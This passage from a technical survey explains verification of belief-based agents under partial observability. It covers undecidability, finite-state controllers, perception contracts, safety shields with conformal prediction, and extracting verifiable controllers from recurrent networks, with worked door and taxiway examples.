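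Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can verify every belief program. Their proof uses *probabilistic automata*, simple machines with a finite number of states that read a string of letters and move to a random next state after each letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine and every threshold ξ, whether some string takes the machine to an accepting state with probability at least ξ. The proof turns each letter into an action and gives the robot this program:

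> While B(accepting) < ξ, pick any action and do it.

Here B(accepting) is the probability the robot assigns to being in an accepting state. The robot receives no observations, so after any string of actions this number equals the probability that the machine accepts that string. The loop can end if and only if a suitable string exists. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so no algorithm can verify every belief program.

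The problem remains undecidable under strong restrictions. In the proof, the effect of each action is fixed, and only the probabilities depend on the current state. A second proof covers the reverse case, in which the probabilities are fixed and the effects depend on the state. Fixed probabilities rule out sensing, since a useful sensor must give different readings in different states. Liu and Lakemeyer leave open the case in which neither the probabilities nor the effects depend on the state. They credit Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) with the result that probabilistic planning is undecidable even without sensors.

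Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, because it leaves only finitely many action sequences and beliefs. The limit alone is not enough for the coffee robot, which may start at infinitely many positions. Liu and Lakemeyer therefore group together all starting points that give the same answers to every test within the limit. For the robot, this leaves three groups: position 0, position −1 and everything further west. Each group gives a finite POMDP, which existing model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can verify. For programs without a step limit, Liu, Huang and colleagues note in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* that there had been no general verification algorithm, and they use symbolic dynamic programming to provide one.

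An algorithm can also decide whether a policy reaches a given set of goal states with probability exactly 1 in a finite POMDP. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 must do so from every state that has any chance of being the actual one. It therefore matters which states are possible but not how probable they are, and the planner can return to belief sets. It starts with all belief sets and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

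1. Forbid every action that could lead to a discarded belief set.
2. Discard every belief set that contains a state from which the remaining actions have no chance of reaching the goal.

If the initial belief set survives, the agent can choose at random among the permitted actions. From every surviving belief set, it then has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. If it keeps acting this way, it reaches the goal with probability 1, just as repeated chopping with a fixed chance of success eventually fells the tree.

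In the door example, suppose that the monster kills anyone who enters its room. When the belief set contains both states, entering either room may be fatal, so both doors are forbidden. Looking doesn't change the belief set, and the agent can't reach the goal without entering a room, so the planner discards the initial belief set. No policy succeeds with probability 1, but the agent can get as close to 1 as required by looking until the lead is large enough. If the monster is asleep and the rooms are lit, the agent can succeed with probability 1 by trying one room and then the other.

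### Controllers with a fixed memory

Checking a given policy is much easier than finding the best one if the policy uses a fixed, finite amount of memory. Such a policy is called a *finite-state controller*, and Berthon and colleagues use this kind of policy for teams of agents. The program that counts the lead is also a finite-state controller, with one memory state for each of the leads −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

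The world state and the memory state together form a *Markov chain*, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The controller determines every action, so no choices remain. The verifier, unlike the agent, may use the hidden state in its calculation. With n world states and m memory states, the chain has at most n · m states.

For the doors, let xₖ be the probability of success when the correct door leads by k (a negative k means that the wrong door leads). The agent succeeds at a lead of two and fails at a lead of minus two, so x₂ = 1 and x₋₂ = 0. In between, each look is right with probability 0.9:

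> x₁ = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · x₀
>
> x₀ = 0.9 · x₁ + 0.1 · x₋₁
>
> x₋₁ = 0.9 · x₀ + 0.1 · 0

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives x₀ = 0.81 + 0.18 · x₀, so x₀ = 0.81/0.82, the same figure as before. Larger problems work the same way, with one linear equation for each state of the chain. If the specification is a temporal formula, the verifier adds the states of an automaton that tracks the formula.

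A designer can therefore search for a good controller of a given size and prove how well it performs. If a controller meets the required bound, the general undecidability result does not matter. If no controller of that size meets it, a larger one still might. For example, the counter with a lead of three achieves 0.9986, which falls short of a required 0.999, but a lead of four achieves 0.99985. Because the general problem is undecidable, no method can tell the designer in every case whether to keep searching.

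### Uncertain error rates

The window's figure of 0.9 would come from tests, so it might be slightly wrong. As in the example of the two companies on a river, a *robust* guarantee must allow for such errors. Suppose the probability of a correct look is between 0.85 and 0.95 and may change from one look to the next. For the policy with a required lead, the worst case is that every look has a 0.85 probability of being correct.

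| Lead required | Success if looks are right with probability 0.9 | Guaranteed success for 0.85 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.9945 |

An agent that must succeed with probability 0.98 therefore needs a lead of three instead of two. In the worst case, this takes 4.24 looks on average.

Widening the range does not protect against errors that repeat. In the warped-glass example, each look on its own is still right with probability 0.9, which lies inside the range, but the guarantee of 0.970 is false. Even if only one window in a hundred always shows the wrong picture and all others err independently, no required lead gives a probability of success above 0.99.

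The designer can add the fault to the hidden state. In the original example with the warped glass, the world then has four states, one for each combination of the treasure's location and the condition of the glass. The first look raises the probability of the right door to 0.9, and further looks correctly leave it there. To do better, the agent needs a sensor that fails for different reasons. If it can also listen at the door, and hears correctly with probability 0.8 regardless of the glass, its belief rises to 0.973 when the two sensors agree and falls to 0.69 when they disagree.

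## Guarantees when perception is learned

A look through the window returned one of two pictures, and tests could establish how often the picture was wrong. A robot with a camera receives images that a neural network turns into estimates of the state, such as "the car ahead is 12 metres away". The planner and the model of how the robot moves can still be explicit, but nobody can write down exactly which images the network gets right.

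In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They tested three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, making 54 scenarios. When the controllers received the true values from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. When they received estimates from two neural networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane.

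A proof that the controllers are safe when the estimates are correct would be valid but would not cover those 45 scenarios. The specification therefore has to state how wrong the estimates may be. If it allows errors of any size, every state is compatible with every estimate, and the agent learns nothing from its camera. With a limit on the errors, the guarantee splits into two claims, much as Dennis and colleagues separated an agent's decisions from its sensors. A verifier can prove the first claim, that the system is safe as long as the errors stay within the limit, but the second, that they do stay within it, depends on data.

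### Confusion matrices as sensor models

One way to state the limit is to give the probability of each error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, do this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the permitted positions into five ranges and the headings into three, and then proceed in four steps:

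1. Run the network on 11,108 images whose true state is known, and count how often each true state leads to each estimate. The table of counts is the *confusion matrix*.
2. Divide each count by the total for its true state. This gives the probability of each estimate in each state, like the observation probabilities of a POMDP.
3. Put these probabilities in place of the camera and the network. Together with simple models of the controller and the plane, they form a Markov chain.
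4. Use a model checker to compute the probability that the plane ever breaks one of the two limits.

The size of the chain depends on the number of possible estimates and not on the size of the network. For the heading, the second step gives these probabilities:

| True heading | Images | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
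| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The first two actions can be worked out by hand. Suppose the plane starts on the line, heading straight. With probability 0.27 the controller turns it right, usually because the network has reported a heading to the left. The plane is now to the right of the line and heading right, so a second right turn would exceed the permitted angle. The controller makes that turn with probability 0.037, almost always because the network reports that the plane is on the line and heading left. The probability of a violation by this route is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%, after two actions. The model checker does the same calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

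Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a guard that uses rules extracted from the network's internal values to detect when an estimate is likely to be wrong. If an image fails this check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it enters a safe mode. About 82% of the images pass. The network gets the heading right for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and the computed risk falls.

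The probabilities in the matrix are estimates. The zero in the table means only that no such error occurred in 2,101 images, which is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.0014 (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the final result, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation did not get past four steps in two hours. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) instead replaces each probability in the model with an interval, so the verifier can compute the worst case, as in the earlier example with a window that was right between 85% and 95% of the time.

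### Contracts on the size of the error

A controller may not need correct estimates, only estimates that are close enough. A *perception contract* states how close. It assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

Conformance means that the network's estimate lies in the set M(x) for every state x and environment considered. Correctness means that the system stays in its safe region if every estimate lies in M(x).

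Together, correctness and conformance imply that the real system is safe. The robot on the number line, whose sensor was wrong by at most one, already had such a contract, with M(x) = {x − 1, x, x + 1}. Correctness was the proof that halting on a reading of at least 3 always stops the robot in the goal region, and conformance was the assumption that the sensor's error never exceeds one. If the sensor contains a neural network, engineers can test conformance on labelled images without running the controller, and prove correctness without analysing the network.

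The two requirements pull in opposite directions. The larger the sets M(x), the more likely the network is to conform and the harder it is to prove the system safe. Li and colleagues search for a balance:

1. Sample states and environments. Fit a centre and a radius for M(x) so that a chosen share of the network's estimates falls inside.
2. Compute all states the system could reach if its estimates came from M(x).
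3. If they all lie in the safe region, stop. If at some time they all lie outside it, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, divide the starting states into smaller groups, drop the environments in which the estimates are worst, and repeat.

The test case was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The environment had two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm found a contract and a set of lighting conditions for which it could prove correctness. Besides the darkest and brightest conditions, it excluded some with nearly normal brightness, where glare from the sun at certain angles kept the network from finding the runway markings. In dim light, the sun at those same angles helped. The aircraft stayed in the safe region in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining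 conditions, but left it in 8 out of 10 landings under the excluded ones.

The algorithm therefore seems good at finding dangerous conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee the safe landings. It requires every estimate to lie in the contract, and only 92.4% of the sampled estimates did. During the 30 landings the share was 98.6%, which still leaves about 14 estimates per landing outside the contract. The evidence that the landings are safe comes from the simulation, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. In a second case study, a drone flying through gates, 72.4% of the sampled estimates met the contract. The drone passed all 20 test flights under the permitted conditions and failed 19 of 20 under the others.

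### Using a contract while the agent runs

At run time the agent has the estimate but not the true state, so it needs to use the contract in reverse. For an estimate y, the *preimage* M⁻¹(y) is the set of all states x for which y is acceptable. This is the set S(o) of states compatible with an observation, which appears in the update rule for belief sets. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a similar map from each estimate to a bound on its error, which the controller can then allow for.

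Miao and colleagues used preimages to correct the simulated car's behaviour. They trained a third network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to return a range of possible states for each estimate. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states, for example the one closest to the car ahead. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

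In the remaining 12 scenarios, Miao and colleagues found that the true state was sometimes outside the predicted range. On test data, the range contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The three controllers used the same networks and were all safe with perfect perception, but one was involved in nine of the 12 failures and another in none. The same perception errors can therefore be harmless with one controller and dangerous with another, which is a good reason not to judge a network by its accuracy alone.

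Acting on the riskiest state also requires that any action that is safe in that state is safe in all the other possible states. This is plausible for braking but can fail for steering. If the vehicle could be near either the left or the right edge of the lane, steering away from one edge means steering towards the other. Miao and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of risk and tuned their risk measure by trial and error to satisfy it.

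### Putting the network into the model

Both of these methods treat the network as a black box. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) instead includes the network in the model, called a *neuro-symbolic POMDP*. The environment has continuous states, such as positions and speeds. At each step, the network classifies the current state as one of finitely many *percepts*, and the agent chooses its action using symbolic rules.

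This works because many networks compute piecewise linear functions, so the states that lead to a given percept form a finite number of polyhedra (regions with flat sides). An algorithm can compute or approximate these regions from the trained network before the agent runs, so S(o) comes from the network itself rather than from a sample of its errors. The planner starts from these regions, divides them further as it evaluates each action, and computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable reward.

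Yan and colleagues applied the method to parking a car and to avoiding collisions between aircraft. They compared it with the more common approach of dividing the state space into a grid and solving the resulting finite POMDP. Their method always gave a tighter lower bound but took longer, because calculations with polyhedra require a lot of computation.

A neuro-symbolic POMDP handles repeated errors correctly. The network always gives the same percept in the same state, so in the model a second look from the same place adds no information. But this requires the modelled state to determine the network's input. For a camera, the state would have to include the rain, the sun and the dirt on the lens, and the model would have to produce the resulting image. Li and colleagues note that the perception software in their landing and drone studies is far beyond what neural network verification tools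 can handle. The method is therefore more suitable for networks that take a few measurements as input. It also maximises a reward, so a designer has to translate the specification into one.

### Shields with a known model

A *shield* removes the actions that could violate the specification and lets the agent choose among the rest, so the agent can be an unverified network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies shields to agents that learn by trial and error and would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

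Their shield keeps a belief set. It calls a belief set *winning* if some policy is certain to avoid all bad states from there and reaches the goal with probability 1. The earlier calculation for success with probability 1 finds such sets by discarding all others. The shield then allows an action only if every belief set that could result is also winning. For two doors with a reliable window in door 1 and a monster that kills anyone who enters its room, this gives:

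| Belief set | Look | Door 1 | Door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(1, outside), (2, outside)} | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| {(1, outside)} | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| {(2, outside)} | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) points out that the winning belief sets do not depend on the model's probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that if the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur but must not omit any that do. If the agent also has to reach a goal, they prove that the model must contain exactly the possible transitions. A shield cannot make the agent reach the goal, because it also allows the agent to keep looking forever. The agent is certain to reach the goal only if it keeps trying all its permitted actions.

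In experiments, agents without a shield sometimes behaved unsafely even after training, and giving them the belief set as an additional input was not enough to make them safe. Shields take time and memory because they must compute and store belief sets. To reduce this, *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) combines winning regions from several smaller models, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses partial shields that limit the size of the belief sets.

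These shields do not work well with a learned sensor. If the network can report any state by mistake, every state stays in the belief set, as with the noisy window, and both doors stay blocked for ever. The shield must ignore improbable errors, so it needs a small set of states that usually contains the true one.

### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a network's single estimate into a *prediction set*, a set of candidates that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. The candidates here are states, although they can also be actions. A common version for classifiers has four steps:

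1. Collect n images with known states that the network has not seen in training. These are the *calibration data*.
2. Give each image a score, such as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score is at most q.

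With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true state is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. So with probability at least 0.95, that score is no higher than q and the prediction set contains the true state. This holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces large sets.

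The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It also holds only on average over all images. If one state accounts for 1% of them, the sets could omit that state every time and still reach 99% coverage.

### The conformal shield

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine prediction sets with a shield. They first build a shield for an agent that perceives its state perfectly. For each state s and action a, a model checker computes the risk σ(s, a). This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the agent does a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at most λ:

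> Δ(s) = { a : σ(s, a) ≤ λ }

At run time, conformal prediction supplies a set C of possible states for each image, and the *conformal shield* allows only the actions that Δ allows in every state in C. In the door example, the shield allows door 1 if C is {1}, but neither door if C is {1, 2}. The shield does not need a model of how the camera produces images. Scarbro and colleagues consider such a model infeasible for taxiing aircraft and list the need for it as a weakness of POMDP-based shields. They add that those shields aim for safety over an unlimited time, whereas a plane that taxis for ever will, in many cases, eventually violate its limits with probability 1.

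Scarbro and colleagues aim to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action has a risk of at most λ. Their argument is that whenever C contains the true state, every allowed action is also allowed in that state. This requires the images at run time to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but the shield changes what the agent does, and so which states it visits and which images it sees. In their abstract, they present this local safety as a result, but in the body of the paper they treat it as a goal. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded agent, building a new shield from these data and repeating the process, but they have not yet investigated whether this works. They also leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

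They do prove a safety guarantee for agents with perfect perception. If the agent starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵀ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, this bound is already 0.96 after 30 steps. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 0.05 over 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017.

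Scarbro and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in place of the plane on a simulated taxiway. They collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. They tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% over runs of up to 30 steps, and compared the results with those of a shield that treats the network's single best estimate as true.

The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but it added a new failure in which the agent gets *stuck* because no action is safe in every state in C. At 95% coverage this was rare, and the agent completed its run more often than with the simpler shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were larger and the agent was very likely to get stuck, so it completed fewer runs. Part of the safety gain at these levels comes from stopping early. A taxiing plane can stop and call the pilot, but a car on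 a motorway may have no safe way to stop. The figures come from a model checker that uses a confusion matrix for the prediction sets, so they assume that errors at different steps are independent.

### Fifty steps at 99% coverage

Suppose that each prediction set contains the true state with probability 0.99 and that the agent takes 50 steps. The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities:

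> P(at least one miss) ≤ 50 × 0.01 = 0.5

The probability that all 50 sets are right is therefore guaranteed only to be at least 0.5. It would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, if misses were independent, and 0.99 if they always occurred together in the same runs, but conformal prediction for single images does not establish either case. A miss may do no harm, so the agent need not crash in half its runs. But the argument for the shield no longer applies in a run with a miss.

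The union bound guarantees 95% over 50 steps only if each set has 99.9% coverage. This takes at least 999 calibration images, because with fewer, position k lies beyond the last score and the method has to include every state. The 825 calibration images in the taxiing study would not be enough. A landing with 1,000 estimates would need 99.995% coverage per step, and so at least 19,999 images.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids the union bound. Each run counts as one data point, and its score is the worst score at any of its 50 steps. With 99 or more calibration runs, the sets are right at all 50 steps of a new run with probability at least 0.99, however the errors within a run depend on each other. The sets become larger, because one bad image determines the score of a whole run. The calibration runs must also come from an agent that behaves like the one in use, which is again a problem because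 the shield changes the agent's behaviour.

The horizon matters even more if the agent remembers earlier observations. The conformal shield uses only the latest image, so a miss at one step does not affect the next set. If the agent instead treated C as S(o) and used it to update a belief set, it would rule out more states and get stuck less often, but a single miss could remove the true state from the belief set for the rest of the run.

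### Repeated errors, missing states and new conditions

The methods depend on different assumptions, so they fail in different circumstances:

| Method | Errors that repeat | States missing from the data | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Computed risk may be far too low | No basis for the probabilities | Probabilities no longer apply |
| Perception contract | Covered while every estimate meets the contract | Contract rests on extrapolation | Conformance needs new tests |
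| Neuro-symbolic POMDP | Covered | Does not arise, but the model must include the state | Covered only if the condition is part of the state |
| Shield with a belief set | Covered if the model allows them | Does not arise, but the model must include the state | Safe unless something the model excludes becomes possible |
| Conformal shield | Misses may cluster in a few runs | Average coverage can hide them | Coverage no longer guaranteed |

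In the two-step taxiing calculation, the network first mistakes a straight heading for a left one, then mistakes a right heading for a left one. The model treats these errors as independent, although a shadow on the taxiway could cause both. If the first error always led to the second, the probability of a violation by this route would be about 9% instead of 1%. The guard has the same weakness. If 18% of images fail its check independently, ten failures in a row are practically impossible, but in fog they may be normal.

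Missing states matter most near the limits of safe operation, where one more error can be fatal and data are scarce. Of the 11,108 taxiway images, 398 show the plane in the range furthest to the left, and the network recognised this position in 25% of them. It was right in 84% of the 4,084 images that show the plane at the centre. As Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest, developers can collect more images from the edges. They can also calibrate prediction sets separately for each state, which takes at least 99 images of every state for 99% coverage.

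Changed conditions are harder to deal with, because the calculations apply only to the earlier ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed, as do Li and colleagues for their contracts. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this assumption by building a separate confusion matrix for each condition, so that good results in daylight cannot hide bad ones at night. The separate matrices also deal with errors that repeat because a condition persists. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) learns a model of the noise in the real environment and adds it to an idealised model of the sensor. Both methods cover only conditions for which somebody has collected data. The landing study suggests the simpler precaution of measuring the light before the approach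 and not landing by camera outside the conditions that the proof covers.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) checks for changed conditions in a separate step. It first derives a model of perception from recorded runs and uses it to prove a bound on the risk. It then uses data from the place where the system will operate to test whether the bound still holds there. If it does not, the designer can find out before anyone relies on the proof, but the test has to be repeated when conditions at the site change.

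## Finding the beliefs of a trained agent

In some agents, a network only estimates the state, and a separate model and controller select the action. Developers train many other agents end to end, as a single network that takes in observations and outputs actions, with all its parameters adjusted together. Such an agent has no belief set for a verifier to inspect.

A network also trivially satisfies the condition for an epistemically feasible program, because it outputs some action for every input. There is always a next action, even if the network has learnt to walk through door 1 without looking. The question for a network is instead whether it has the information that makes its action the right one.

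Under Moses's definition, which ascribes knowledge from outside, the agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which the network has the same memory and receives the same observation. Memory and observation determine the action, so the Knowledge of Preconditions principle applies. For example, if in every possible run the network enters a room only when the treasure is in it, then it knows where the treasure is whenever it enters.

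A proof about behaviour is therefore enough, and nobody has to locate the belief inside the network. But the proof must cover every possible run, which requires a model of the environment and a way to check the network against that model. Researchers have tried to replace the network with something easier to check, to read beliefs from its internal activations, and to infer from its abilities what it must have learnt.

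### Turning a network into a controller

Agents that need memory often use a *recurrent neural network*. After each observation, the network updates a vector of numbers and uses it to compute the next action. Researchers call this vector the hidden state, but "memory vector" is clearer because it belongs to the agent, not the world. The vector can take infinitely many values. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out that the success rate of such a network usually has to be estimated by simulation. A model checker can calculate the success rate of a finite-state controller.

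Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a recurrent policy network's memory into a finite set of states. They insert a small network that compresses the memory vector into a few units, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs the vector from them. For the video game Pong, three memory states and ten distinct observations were enough for a perfect policy.

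Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine this technique with verification. They start with a trained network, a POMDP and a specification, and proceed as follows:

1. Insert a bottleneck with B units, which allows at most 3ᴮ memory states.
2. Run the modified network in the POMDP. Record which memory state follows which, after which action and observation. These records form the controller's transition table, and the network's output layer supplies its action probabilities.
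3. Combine the controller with the POMDP into a Markov chain, and let a model checker test the specification.
4. If the specification fails, find the combinations of world state and memory state that are critical for the failure. If the controller acts almost at random there, train the network further, starting from those states. Otherwise, allow more memory states and extract again.

The last step treats near-random choices as a sign that the network has not learnt what to do, and firm but wrong choices as a sign that the controller has merged situations that call for different actions. In the paper's example, three states look the same to the agent, which has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller that has one memory state and always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choices are not random, so the procedure adds a second memory state. The new controller can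 alternate between up and down, and it meets the specification.

The table shows some of the results. For the mazes and grids, the figure is the expected cost of reaching the goal, so lower is better. For navigation, it is the probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. SolvePOMDP is a conventional planner that computes near-optimal policies.

| Problem | World states | Memory states | Extracted controller | SolvePOMDP |
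|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(2) | 14 | 3 | 5.34 | 5.23 |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3 | 13.29 | 12.04 |
| Grid(4) | 16 | 7 | 4.20 | 4.13 |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 9 | 5.91 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 16 | 35.32 | Out of memory |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | Not applicable |

Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum. This is about right for the smallest problems, but the cost is 10% above the optimum in Maze(5) and 9% above it in Grid(5), the largest problems SolvePOMDP could handle. For larger problems, there is no optimum to compare with. The verified figures do not depend on this comparison, since the model checker calculated them for the controller itself.

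The bottleneck matters because it derives the structure of the memory from the network. The method's predecessor, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), also restricted a network to finite memory, but with a memory structure designed by hand. In Grid(25), the controller with handmade memory has an expected cost of 531, compared with 35 for the controller whose memory structure comes from the network.

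The retraining step can fail to teach the agent to look before it acts, because the new training examples come from a policy that sees the full state. In the two-door example, this policy walks straight to the treasure without looking through the window. A network that imitates it learns to enter each door half the time, because its observations are the same whichever door leads to the treasure. The benchmarks do not expose this weakness because every action in them is a move in one of four directions, so the agent never has to choose between acting and looking.

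Hudák and colleagues update this approach with Lexpop, a system that trains a recurrent network on fast simulations of a known POMDP and then extracts a controller from the network's inputs and outputs alone. One extraction method infers an automaton from recorded runs. The other trains a second, interpretable network to replace the original and lets the designer choose the controller's size. They report that Lexpop outperforms the best existing planners on problems with large state spaces.

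They also handle a finite set of POMDPs, any of which could be the real one. For example, the set could contain one POMDP for a window that is right 85% of the time and another for one that is right 95% of the time. After each extraction, a verifier finds the POMDP in which the controller does worst, adds it to the training set and starts the next round. The final guarantee holds for the worst POMDP in the set.

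### What the proof covers

The model checker's proof covers only the controller, which may be an imperfect copy of the network. Suppose a network has learnt to look at the doors until one leads by three, with a window that is right 90% of the time. Before it enters, the network has to distinguish five leads, from −2 to 2. A bottleneck with one unit allows only three memory states, so the controller must merge some of these leads. If the controller then enters at a lead of two, the model checker will correctly report a success rate of 0.988, while the network succeeds with probability 0.9986. Here the network does better than the controller, but it could just as well do worse.

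*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes narrowing the gap by training the discretised network to imitate the original. But close imitation is not enough to transfer a guarantee. Suppose the controller provably succeeds in 98% of runs of 50 steps, and the network agrees with it at each step with probability 0.99. By the union bound, the two may diverge in up to half of all runs, so the network is guaranteed to succeed in only 48%. To guarantee 95%, the probability of disagreement at each step could be at most 0.0006. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 100 runs without a disagreement. A designer could instead test the network directly, which takes about 60 runs without a failure to confirm a 95% success rate with the same confidence.

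The sensible course is therefore to deploy the controller and use the network only to find it. The guarantee then applies in full, provided the POMDP is accurate. This works as long as a small controller is good enough.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this approach works for large networks, because dividing the memory into discrete states scales exponentially with the size of the memory vector. In the results above, however, the designer chose the number of units in the bottleneck, and nine memory states were enough for a world with 160,000 states. The objection is stronger for tasks that require the agent to remember a lot.

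Their alternative is to check the network itself. Fix a situation and the observation o that the agent receives in it. Let f(h, o) be positive if a network with memory vector h avoids the undesired action. With H\* for the set of *feasible* memory vectors, those that could have arisen on the way to this situation, the definition is:

> violation ⟺ there is an h in H\* with f(h, o) ≤ 0

To find out what an agent knows, a verifier fixes the agent's memory and considers every state the world could be in. Here it instead fixes the state of the world and considers every memory the agent could have. Doing this for every situation would cover the same combinations of memory and world state in a different order.

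H\* is the difficult part. Older tools enclose the memory vectors in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. For the doors, the box might include a memory of two looks in total and a lead of three, which no run can produce, so the tool may report a violation that can never happen. Calculating exactly how much of H\* leads to violations is #P-hard, so no efficient method exists under standard assumptions.

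Marzari and Marchesini therefore estimate this quantity. They collect memory vectors from the policy's runs, train a classifier to recognise feasible ones, draw random vectors that the classifier accepts, and count violations. They also derive error bounds that show how many samples they need. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate a share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

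The result measures the share of the memory space that leads to violations, but it is presented as the probability of undesired behaviour. The two are equal only if all feasible memories are equally likely, but an agent may hold a few of them in most of its runs and the rest almost never. The classifier also learns from runs during training, so the bounds do not cover memories that arise only under new conditions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent policies as an open challenge, along with how to define what to verify when decisions depend on history.

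### Reading beliefs from activations

A network that tracks a hidden state well might contain something like a belief distribution. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence, and its *residual stream* is the list of numbers it passes from layer to layer.

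The training sequences came from known random processes with hidden states, so the researchers could calculate the correct belief distribution after every symbol. With three hidden states, each distribution is a point in a triangle. For one of the processes, the points that can occur form a fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that closely reproduced this fractal.

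This makes sense, because the belief distribution contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. But the networks only predicted symbols and never had to act. The test also required knowing the process, because without it there would have been no correct beliefs to compare with.

Finding a belief in an agent's activations does not show that the agent uses it. Suppose three networks each look through the noisy window three times and then enter a room. A look counts as +1 if it favours door 1 and −1 if it favours door 2. The lead is the sum of the three looks, and it determines the belief distribution. A *probe*, a simple function fitted to the activations, can recover the lead from all three networks.

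| Network | What it stores | Which door it enters | Success | Does flipping the lead change the door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The lead | The one that leads | 0.972 | Yes |
| B | The lead and the last look | The one the last look favours | 0.9 | No |
| C | Each look separately | The one that most looks favour | 0.972 | Not necessarily |

Network B contains an accurate belief but does not use it to choose its actions. To detect this, researchers *intervene* by overwriting the decoded quantity while the network runs and checking whether the action changes accordingly. If we change the lead from 1 to −1, network A switches to the other door, but network B does not.

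An intervention on network C can mislead us. The network never adds up the looks, so the probe has to. Suppose the network has stored +1, +1 and −1. The smallest change that lowers the sum from 1 to −1 subtracts 2/3 from each number, leaving 1/3, 1/3 and −5/3. If the network decides by counting positive numbers, it still counts two and enters door 1. We might conclude that the network ignores the evidence, although it uses all the evidence. The intervention has produced a memory that no run can produce, which is the same problem that Marzari and Marchesini found in the older verification tools.

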